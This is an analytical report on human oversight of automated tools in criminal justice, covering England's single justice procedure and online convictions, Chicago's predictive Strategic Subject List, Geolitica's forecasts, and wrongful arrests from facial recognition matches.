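Routine probably explains this. A magistrate with a pile of nearly identical, uncontested cases checks whether the evidence fits the charge and assumes the prosecutor has sent the charge to the right place. Having a person make the decision therefore did not ensure that anyone examined the case. This closely resembles automation bias, except that the output the magistrates accepted came from a company's prosecution department, not a machine.

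Supporters of automation can fairly cite this example. A program that accepted only offences on an approved list would have rejected charges under the 1889 Act from the first day, provided the companies entered the offence correctly. The planned online procedure would have used such a list. Computers do this dull checking much more reliably than people, and using them for it does not require removing the magistrate.

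### What consent can and cannot justify

The government's *Impact assessment online convictions* compares online conviction with sending every eligible case through the single justice procedure, not with a full trial. A magistrate reading the file contributes very little when a passenger knows she had no ticket and has nothing to add. Online, she would learn the exact penalty before deciding, pay it at once and be finished, while magistrates did more serious work. Most people who answered the question in the 2016 consultation supported the idea, though 20% disagreed, some because no judge would be involved.

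The savings are less convincing. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* (2024), the Ministry of Justice expected no significant effect on the public sector and an initial loss of £168,000 in income. Savings would come later, "as more offences get added to the system", and the ministry planned a review within two years with a view to adding offences. The government therefore defended the scheme as safe because it covered three trivial offences and as worthwhile because it would eventually cover more, but these arguments can't both apply to the same version of the scheme.

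Critics mostly doubted that the consent would mean much. Transform Justice questioned whether defendants would understand the law well enough to give up a fair and public hearing. For example, a passenger who boards at a station where the only ticket machine is broken may well have a defence, but she knows that she travelled without a ticket, so "guilty" seems the honest answer. A lawyer would ask about the machine, and so might a magistrate if the passenger had mentioned it, but the online form would convict her once she pleaded guilty.

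Fair Trials' *Online guilty pleas*, from a group that campaigns for the rights of accused people, lists safeguards for any system in which people give up a trial:

- access to a lawyer, which should be compulsory
- fuller disclosure of the case against them
- rules on when they can agree
- scrutiny by a judge
- collection of data
- limits on the benefits offered for pleading guilty

It concluded that the government's scheme, as originally proposed, appeared to meet only the requirements on disclosure and benefits. The ministry later promised to publish how many people received the offer, how many accepted and how many changed their minds during the cooling-off period. Those figures would be useful, but they would not show how many of the people who accepted and did not withdraw had a defence. Finding that out would require interviewing people from a sample of accepted cases.

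Fair Trials also objected that vulnerable defendants would have to recognise that they needed help and then find it themselves. The government replied that each screen would have plain instructions, that telephone support would be available, and that defendants could choose a magistrate or a hearing instead. These measures work for someone who knows they find computers difficult, but do much less for someone who completes the process easily while misunderstanding what a conviction means.

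The ministry had a better answer on mitigation, meaning circumstances that make an offence less serious. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes it as saying that only people who "offer no mitigating circumstances" could use the procedure, and that anyone who wanted to explain themselves could still go to a magistrate. But the equalities statement admits that poorer people might pay more online than a magistrate would fine them, because the standard penalty does not depend on income, while richer people would probably pay less. It says that poorer defendants "should be motivated to opt out", since the website would tell them that a magistrate considers their means.

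To do that, a person on a low income would have to turn down a known bill of about £100 plus costs in favour of an unknown one, and she might have to wait for it. Cases in the magistrates' courts were taking an average of 191 days from offence to completion in 2025, although that figure includes far more complicated cases. If defendants did choose as the government expected, rich and poor would each take the cheaper route, which may be partly why the government forecast a loss of income.

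Consent is most useful against errors that the accused can recognise. A passenger knows better than any magistrate whether she was on the train, but she is much less likely to know that a defence exists or that the prosecutor has used the wrong Act. The convictions in the void cases would have been just as unlawful if every passenger had agreed to them. Official evidence can also persuade innocent people that they must be guilty, as probably happened to some of the drivers flagged by England's faulty speed cameras.

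This makes the prosecutor's judgement more important, because an automatic conviction involves no other official. Before charging anyone, a prosecutor should ask whether the case is in the public interest. A train company that has lost a fare has a financial interest in the answer, and under the 2022 Act it would also set the costs. In the foreword to the 2025 consultation, as 2 Hare Court summarise it, the minister accepted that no quality assurance process ensures that private prosecutors properly consider the public interest.

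### Proposals for reform

Recent proposals have concentrated on those prosecutors. A consultation opened in March 2025, prompted by the railway cases and the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers on the evidence of a faulty computer system. The Justice Gap's *Government announces overhaul of private prosecutions* lists proposals for a compulsory code of practice, regular inspections, accreditation, and sanctions for prosecutors who fall short. One chapter of the consultation dealt with safeguards in the single justice procedure.

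The Magistrates' Association defends the procedure as a quick way to clear minor cases, but calls for "fundamental reform", with more outside scrutiny and better protection for vulnerable people (*Magistrates back reforms to the regulation of private prosecutors*). The Bar Council, which represents barristers, said that both private prosecutions and the single justice procedure had led to miscarriages of justice (*Private prosecution safeguards must be put in place*).

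The consultation closed in May 2025. Ministers first expected to respond that year, but later said only that they would do so "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Prosecutions*. A code of practice could require a train company to check its legal powers and read a passenger's explanation before it prosecutes. That would help under either procedure, but it would matter more for online convictions, because no magistrate would be there to notice what the company missed.

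## Chicago's list of likely offenders and later police prediction

The magistrates in the railway cases judged whether a passenger had already broken the law, but police also decide whom and where to watch before anyone has committed an offence. In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using computer models to help with these decisions, producing the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in gun violence. The list was a decision support system because it gave officers a name and a score and left them to choose what to do.

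### Who got on the list

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of Chicago's list for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model from police records, following research that found that people whose associates die in homicides face a higher risk themselves.

The model used only two facts about each person with an arrest record. One was how many people arrested with him later became homicide victims. The other was how many such victims were one step further away, arrested with someone who had been arrested with him. The model counted these links over the previous five years and gave more weight to recent ones. Each extra link raised the score by more than the one before.

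The score estimated a person's risk of being killed, not his risk of killing someone, and did not factor in whether he had ever hurt anyone. Later versions estimated the chance that someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The fifth version used arrests for weapons, violence and drugs, the number of times a person had been shot or assaulted, his age at his latest arrest and any gang affiliation.

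From the start, people helped decide who went on the list. Headquarters staff were supposed to take the 20 highest scorers in each of the 22 police districts, plus everyone above a fixed score. In practice they also used their own intelligence and left some high scorers off. In March 2013 they sent the district commanders a list of 426 people.

### What commanders did with a score

The commanders got no specific guidance on what to do about people on the list. According to interviews, commanders in seven districts sent officers to contact them, usually at home. In ten districts, commanders told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other five did some of both. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the presentations researchers observed at police management meetings. When senior officers gave advice, it included finding ways to detain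 listed people for long periods. Only one district had a formal programme, in which the commander or her stand-in visited listed people with a charity worker to warn them that they were in danger.

The model's score was not enough to determine which approach was right, because it did not distinguish likely victims from likely attackers. A gambler in debt to a gang and the man who collects the gang's debts could have the same score, even though the gambler may need protection from the collector.

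### RAND's evaluation

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers could not run an experiment. Instead, they compared what happened to listed people over the next year with what happened to 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted the unlisted group to closely resemble the listed people in age, race, arrest history and previous contact with police, then adjusted for the remaining differences in risk.

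Being on the list did not measurably change a person's chance of being shot or killed. After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer homicides a month, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested earlier start dates, so the decline had begun before the list could have caused it.

The list did affect police behaviour. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded police contact, though not significantly more likely to be arrested overall. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Shooting arrests were also the only one of the five measures of gun violence to show a significant effect, so the result may be partly due to chance.

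Police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this might have helped solve more shootings. It might also have led officers to arrest people on weak evidence. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, found that people eligible for the pilot list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. This is only one student's analysis, and an acquittal does not prove innocence, but the finding is a reason to doubt that extra arrests were a success.

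The forecasts show the problem of base rates. People on the list were 233 times as likely to die in a homicide as the average Chicago resident, but only three of the 426 did, and another 402 homicide victims in the city were not on the list. The model's developers later claimed that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is much better, but about 284 of the 400 were not involved.

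Chicago police made a stronger claim in 2016, saying that three out of four shooting victims that year had been on the list, which by then had more than 1,000 names. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) reports this claim with scepticism. A longer list can include more victims without being better at predicting who they will be. In the year that RAND studied, 79% of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list of every Chicagoan with one would have included nearly four-fifths of the victims but been useless for deciding whom to visit.

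John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the programme than on the idea behind it, according to Fortune (2016). The evaluation can't settle this, because most districts did too little with the list to show whether a good response would have worked.

### The inspector general's findings and the end of the programme

The programme grew anyway, and by July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The model covered everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation, which could include a man arrested for speeding but left out gunshot victims with no arrests.

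The inspector general's office called the scores unreliable. The police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores. Officers also misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were members. According to the department's own data, 16.3% were confirmed members.

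All sworn officers could look up a score, whether or not their work required it, and from 2015 they included scores in arrest reports. The county sheriff's office also had access, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency did. The police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors.

The inspectors' most serious concern was that the model counted arrests even when no conviction followed, so a wrongful arrest could raise someone's score. The score could then help trigger a "custom notification", in which the police offered social services. Under police rules, people who had received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if no court had found the original arrest justified.

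The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. It had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models, but still did not have the university's latest version when it decided to stop.

### How patrols can confirm a forecast

In *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, describes a feedback loop much like the self-fulfilling prophecy that Bennett Moses and Chan feared.

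Suppose two neighbourhoods, East and West, each have 200 drug offences a month. The police have 20 officers to divide between them, and each officer discovers two offences a month. By chance, East starts with 11 officers and West with nine. A program then moves one officer each month to whichever neighbourhood had more recorded offences.

| Month | Officers in East | Officers in West | Offences recorded in East | Offences recorded in West |
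|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

1. East has slightly more officers, so the police record slightly more offences there.
2. The program treats the records as a measure of crime and sends East another officer.
3. That officer discovers two more offences in East, while West loses the two that he would have found there.
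4. The next month's records show a wider gap, so the program moves another officer.

After ten months, the records show no drug offences in West, although 200 still occur there each month. The program's predictions also appear to have been right every time.

The result depends on the rule for moving officers. If the program divided them in proportion to recorded offences, East would keep 11 and West nine, and the gap would neither grow nor be corrected. The loop is weaker for crimes that victims report, since people usually report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. If patrols deter offenders, recorded crime may fall where officers go, which would also weaken the loop.

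The Markup found little sign of a short-term feedback loop when it compared predictions with arrests in 11 American police departments. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. In Chicago, extra police contact could have led to arrests that raised a person's score, but RAND did not find a significant rise in arrests overall. The design of these systems makes a feedback loop a real danger, but there is little evidence that one occurred in these places.

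### Geolitica in Plainfield

The software in The Markup's comparison was Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021. It used crime reports to predict where and when certain crimes would happen, marking each location on a map with a box that covered an area about 500 feet across. To test these predictions, researchers need to know which boxes the police visited, because an officer's presence might have prevented a crime. The Markup asked 38 police departments for this information, but only the one in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough of it.

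The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 for places that officers had not visited. It counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported the predicted type of crime in the predicted box during the predicted shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and serious assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

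These rates make the software look slightly worse than it was. It issued about 80 predictions a day, but the city recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period, or about one a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster who had to issue 80 a day would have been right only 1.4% of the time. But the software anticipated only 34 of the 336 crimes, so officers who visited all 80 predicted boxes each day would still have been in the wrong place for 90% of the crimes. The Markup judged it slightly better than choosing places at random.

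The comparison omits unreported crimes and covers a single city with little crime. Plainfield's officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, although they had paid $20,500 for the first year. This helped the test, because patrols sent in response to the predictions could have changed where crime occurred, but it also suggests that the officials found the product of little use. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. In 2023 the magazine Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year.

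### The case for forecasting

A commander who ignores the software must still decide where to send 20 officers, and will rely on memory, habit or whichever residents complain most. These are also ways of forecasting crime. An officer who has spent years making arrests in East has the same skewed evidence as the program, and no one can inspect how the officer weighs it. Chicago's inspector general recognised this and told the department to check whether its officers' other methods of identifying people at risk could predict anything.

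The evidence for concentrating patrols is also stronger than the failures in Chicago and Plainfield suggest. Crime clusters tightly. The Markup cites a study in which 4.5% of Seattle's blocks accounted for half of all reported incidents over 14 years. Hot-spot policing focuses officers on small areas like these. Saunders and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that crime control programmes aimed at places had been the most successful.

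The evidence that software improves on an ordinary crime map is weaker. One review describes two field experiments. In the first, the program identified risky places better than crime analysts did, and crime fell; the software's developers helped write up that study. The second found no reduction in property crime compared with the usual hot-spot methods, though it may have been too small to detect one. Police in Elgin, Illinois, complained that Geolitica's predictions resembled what they could have worked out themselves.

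Supporters of Chicago's list said it let police focus on a few dangerous people instead of treating whole neighbourhoods as suspects, according to Upturn's *In 3 Years, Chicago Police Have Tripled Their Use of a Secret*, which is critical of the list. This is a good argument for a list of 426 people, if the police choose them well, but it is much less convincing for a model that scores almost 400,000.

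### What happens to the person forecast

Police in Pasco County, Florida, used their predictions more than Chicago's commanders did. The sheriff's office listed people, many of them under 18, as "prolific offenders" using what the plaintiffs' lawyers called "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". A separate programme flagged pupils as "at risk" if they got a single D in a semester, were absent three or four times in a quarter, or had been the victim of a crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*.

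Deputies then repeatedly visited the listed people and their families. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that deputies looked for reasons to issue citations, such as long grass or missing house numbers. Darlene Deegan, whose son was on the list, was fined $3,000, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit Over* (2024). One deputy wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

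Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented Deegan and three other residents when they sued, so his account is one-sided. In 2021 the sheriff's office denied that this was predictive policing and said that the programme relied on people's criminal histories (Insurance Journal, 2021). But in the settlement of December 2024, the office admitted that its checks had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights in three ways, and promised never to resume the programme. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' association risk fund, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

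People, not a spreadsheet, decided that deputies would measure residents' grass. Newark, New Jersey, responded to a forecast very differently. Its analysis showed that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots, so a housing organisation used the data to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Somebody still has to choose whether to respond to a forecast of violence with a warning, an arrest, a job offer or a street light.

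A police force could automate that choice too, for example by sending a deputy to every address above a certain score. Someone would still have to pick the response before setting the score, because the harm done by a false positive depends on the response. If Chicago had offered job training to the 400 people at the top of its improved list, the 284 who were not involved in gun violence would have lost nothing. If it had sent officers to their homes every day, it would have punished those 284 people for violence that never happened. Saunders and colleagues also argue that false positives matter less when the response is cheap and harmless than when it is invasive.

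They also cite the legal scholar Michael Tonry's argument that predictions are less troubling in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice, because a judge will review the case before any punishment. (Judges themselves use risk scores when deciding on bail.) Pasco County is a strong counterexample, because the repeated visits were themselves a punishment and no judge had to approve them. The sheriff's office admitted that the visits were unlawful only after a lawsuit that lasted more than three years.

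### The European ban and Britain's Police.AI

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ban covers police forces and anyone using such a system on their behalf, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Official non-binding guidelines list nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt as examples of personality traits.

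Because of the word "solely", police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to criminal activity, as Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, explains. Chicago's list would be hard to judge under this rule because a police force could argue that arrests and shootings are objective facts, but the model did not require suspicion that the person was involved in a particular crime.

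Britain's national plans for police AI in 2026 are mostly about work other than prediction. In January the Home Office announced £115 million for AI in policing, including a national centre called Police.AI (Science & Technology in Policing, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, 2026). Lord Katz (2026), a minister, wrote that the centre would focus on time-consuming administrative tasks such as preparing case files and reviewing CCTV. When the centre launched in June, the funding was £75 million over three years, part of a £140 million programme that also pays for more facial recognition units.

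The UK government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, lists the first year's priorities as sorting digital evidence, detecting deepfakes and returning stolen tools to their owners. None of these involves predicting who will offend. Individual forces may have their own plans. The centre has promised a public register of the AI tools that police use, with a first version due by the autumn.

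## Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition software suggests who somebody is, unlike Chicago's list, which forecast what people might do. An officer decides whether to act on the suggestion, so the software formally counts as decision support. In practice, it may do more than support the decision if the officer checks little before making an arrest.

### Live and retrospective searches

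The software turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for other photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. The police choose a threshold, and the software ignores every pair that scores below it. South Wales Police set theirs at 0.64 and Essex Police at 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The two forces use different suppliers, so the numbers aren't comparable. A score of 0.64 also doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that two photographs show the same person, and it has no bearing on whether that person committed a crime.

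In live matching, cameras scan people as they walk past and compare them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. An officer who gets an alert has to establish whether the match is correct. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live matching, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

A retrospective search compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with the faces in a large database. The UK's Police National Database has more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and the result goes to an investigator. The investigator has a harder job than the officer beside the camera, because she must find out whether someone who merely resembles the suspect had anything to do with the crime.

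The risk of a false match also grows with the number of faces searched. Suppose, using a made-up rate, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A passer-by checked against a watchlist of 4,000 people would have a 0.4% chance of setting off a false alert. A search of 16.5 million records would return 16 or 17 innocent people on average, whether or not the offender was in the database.

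South Wales Police used facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, with what the force said was a watchlist of half a million custody images. ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate* reports 2,297 false alerts and 173 true ones, so 93% were wrong. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives a slightly different count, with 97% wrong. The force partly blamed poor photographs and an old algorithm. Chris de Silva of NEC, which supplied the software, told ZDNet that the company preferred live watchlists of tens of thousands of people or fewer. By 2022 the force had no false alerts.

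### Western Australia's error rate

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026, using cameras on or beside marked vehicles. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports a watchlist of around 4,000 people and gives results for the first week. Later totals are in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* and Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*.

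| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts as a share of faces | Wrong alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The police publicised the share of scanned faces that produced a wrong alert, which was 0.00065%, or about one in 153,000. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van. Someone stopped after an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, because the people who passed without an alert don't affect the chance that her alert was wrong. About one in 32 of the 292 alerts was wrong. The officer needs this figure too. If he took 0.00065% as the chance that he had stopped the wrong person, he would underestimate that chance by a factor of nearly 5,000.

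An error rate of 3% is still low, and the police seem to have handled the errors well. Under the force's policy, an alert alone was not grounds for arrest, and European law has a similar rule for live systems. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers had questioned all nine people and arrested none, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Someone stopped by an officer can usually clear up a mistake by showing a driving licence.

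Bill Rowlings, who runs the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, rejected the police figure for another reason. He said the error rate would be known only when the 122 people arrested had been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. Convictions would help to show whether the arrests were worthwhile, but they don't measure whether the software recognised the right face. A court can acquit someone the software identified correctly, and many of these arrests did not depend on new evidence of a crime. In the first three months, 36 of the 79 arrests were on outstanding warrants.

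More seriously, the figures leave out wanted people who walked past unrecognised. The police could estimate how many there were by putting volunteers on the watchlist and counting how often the cameras missed them.

Even a low error rate can also lead to regular mistakes if the police scan enough people. At the trial's rate, scanning each of Greater Perth's 2.4 million residents once a day would produce about 16 wrong alerts daily. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre doubted that scanning more than a million people was proportionate. More accurate software would not answer that objection, because it would still scan everyone who walks past.

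### From a match to an arrest in Detroit

Retrospective searches have led to worse mistakes. One of the best documented began in October 2018, when a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Detroit shop. The police arrested Robert Williams for the theft. He later sued the city with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the case revealed how the police had identified him as a suspect.

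Michigan State Police used a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to search a database of photographs. An old driving licence photograph of Williams ranked only ninth, but an analyst picked it out as a possible match. The report to the Detroit police warned that the match was an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

A detective should then have looked for evidence that Williams had been at the shop, but nobody asked Williams where he had been. He had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft, while driving home from work.

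Instead, the police put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. When she picked Williams, the police treated her choice as an identification by a witness. The detective applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the lawsuit, did not tell the magistrate how weak this evidence was. The magistrate signed the warrant, so the last check before the arrest also failed.

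In January 2020 the police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody properly compared him with the photograph until he was in the interview room, where he held the picture next to his face and the detectives could see that it showed someone else. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The analyst, the contractor, the detective and the magistrate had all made a decision about Williams, but their only evidence was his resemblance to a man in a blurry picture. An opinion article in Eurasia Review explains why the line-up added little. A search through a huge database finds a person who looks like the thief. A witness who is then shown his photograph may well pick him for the same reason the software did, so her choice does not give the police an independent reason to suspect him.

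Under the June 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer base a line-up on a facial recognition lead alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on such a lead and the line-up that followed from it. Detectives must document independent and reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it. The city also agreed to audit its earlier cases. Eurasia Review's article turns these rules into a simple test, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what still connects the suspect to the crime. In Williams's case, that would have left no evidence against him.

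The rules will probably prevent some correct arrests in Detroit, because some offenders leave no evidence except their face on video. They also apply only in that city. In 2021, police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant after a search wrongly linked her to a bank fraud there. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed. The ACLU counts her as the fourteenth publicly known person in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match.

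Fourteen cases is a small number for a country with thousands of police forces, but it includes only those that became public, and a suspect may never find out that the police used the software. In January 2025, The Washington Post found that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records of their searches had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This shows that Detroit's police were not unusual in treating a lead as proof, but because the finding counts departments, it doesn't show how often officers skip the checks or how many of those arrested were innocent.

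### Alvi Choudhury and the English inspection

British ministers describe a facial recognition match as "only ever one piece of intelligence", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. An operator checks the software's suggestions, and investigators are then supposed to find other evidence before they act.

Alvi Choudhury's arrest suggests how human review of a match can fail. Press reports said police arrested him at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, after a retrospective search matched him with CCTV footage. The force reportedly said its officers had made their own visual assessment and thought he was the man in the footage. If so, they reviewed the match only by looking at the same face again. The missing check was the one in Detroit, for evidence that he had been anywhere near the crime. The police held him for nine hours, according to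 Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group. The group also mentions a roofer from London whose case reached court.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how forces in England and Wales and the National Crime Agency use facial recognition searches. It considered them a valuable way to identify suspects and missing or dead people, but found that some less experienced investigators did not know they had to corroborate a match, according to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

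That is direct evidence of automation bias, though the inspectors could not say how common it was. Officers' ignorance explains some of it. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that roughly a third of officers either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered a Home Office survey could not remember any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the true share may be quite different.

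British police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, and forces are supposed to audit 1% of them. According to figures LBC took from the inspectors' report, 12 forces in England and Wales audited at least that share. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and the other 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

Poor records also make it hard to tell whether the software has harmed some groups more than others. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm on people who were not in the database. At the match threshold the police were using, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The police raised the threshold, which reduced both wrong and useful matches. The share of searches that produced a possible match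 reportedly fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and police chiefs lowered the threshold again in the same month they announced the increase.

The inspectors could not establish "with certainty" whether this bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. A force can hardly tell if it does not record why it suspected someone. The government plans to replace the algorithm in 2027 with one that did much better in independent tests, but officers will still have to recognise the false matches it produces.

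### How well people check a face

Checking a face match is much harder than telling a phone from a wallet, because the software has searched millions of faces for the ones that look most like the suspect. The wrong people it returns are therefore the ones a reviewer is most likely to mistake for the suspect.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested how well people check an algorithm's suggested matches. They gave people a photograph and a list of similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a passport database, and asked whether any of them showed the same person. With adult faces, people were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points. Training or careful selection therefore probably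 helps, but years of ordinary practice did not seem to.

In a second experiment, reported in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were after reading that a computer or a person had judged them to be the same or different. The volunteers' ratings shifted towards the earlier judgement, and it made no difference whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. They were still about as good at telling matching pairs from different ones, but they needed less resemblance to call two faces a match if they had read that the faces were the same.

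The effect therefore extends beyond trust in machines, and a colleague's opinion could mislead an officer just as easily. At little cost, a force could ask a second examiner to compare the photographs without telling her what the software or the first examiner had concluded, and include some pairs that it knows show different people. However, the volunteers in these experiments had only photographs to go on. A detective can also check phone records or call an employer, and skill at comparing faces would not replace those checks.

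### When the match outranks the documents

Some officers use facial recognition to identify a person in front of them. British police call this operator-initiated facial recognition, and the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists it as a third type alongside live and retrospective searches. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers do the same with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs and returns a name and immigration details.

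This should be the safest of the three uses, because the person can answer questions and show documents. But in 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon, both wrong.

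Thompson is a political opponent of the administration and was describing a private briefing, and one woman's case can't establish an error rate. If officers follow the policy he described, though, they can't reject the app's match even when they have better evidence. The app then does more than support their decision, and their role falls short of human review.

### Losing the skill to investigate

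Elizabeth Joh, the law professor who thought that traffic cameras would end pretext stops, argues in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* that officers will lose skills they stop using. She compares them to a metalworker who used to file parts by hand but gradually forgets the craft as machines do more of the work and the job becomes operating them. Joh thinks software is already taking over the task of recognising suspicious behaviour, perhaps the skill people most associate with police.

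This matters in court because American judges defer to police expertise. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that allowed officers to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, the Supreme Court relied on the judgement of an officer with 30 years' experience of detecting theft. Later decisions gave officers credit for noticing things that would look innocent to an untrained person. Joh argues that this deference has no basis if the suspicion comes from a machine. An officer who stopped a man because of an alert may have no insight of her own to explain to the judge, who should then ask how the software works and how often it is wrong.

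The English inspection offers her some support. Less experienced investigators were more likely to request facial recognition searches and understood the technology's limits less well. If they always start with a search, they may never learn how to build a case without one. But new detectives have always known less than experienced ones, and a single inspection cannot show whether today's new detectives are worse than those of 20 years ago.

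Her argument also applies to some skills better than others. If passport staff who compare strangers' faces every day are no better at it than students, officers have little skill at it to lose. But they could lose the habit of asking what else connects a suspect to the crime, and Williams's arrest shows what can happen when officers don't ask.

### Arrests and eyewitnesses

Supporters can point to people the police had failed to find by other means. In Perth, the cameras picked out a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court over child sex offences. They also led officers to a woman whose arrest warrant had been outstanding for 426 days. London's Metropolitan Police credited live matching with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The Home Office (2026) claims in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that the technology helps catch thousands of dangerous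 criminals every year.

The totals are hard to check. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions from live matching. The inspectors found that forces could not clearly show that retrospective searches had improved their performance. Even a complete count of arrests would include some people officers would have found anyway. In South Wales, spending of £3.5 million led to 93 arrests over several years, or about £38,000 each, though much of the money went on starting the programme. The Met reported only one false alert from almost half a million scans in a Croydon pilot, but according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, it had not released the full evaluation.

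The better argument for the technology is that without it the police would rely more on human memory. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, found that mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to about seven in ten of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Because these cases are all wrongful convictions, the figure doesn't measure how often witnesses are wrong in general, but it does show that police without facial recognition would also arrest innocent people. A good algorithm with a clear photograph may well be more reliable than a frightened person who saw a stranger for ten seconds.

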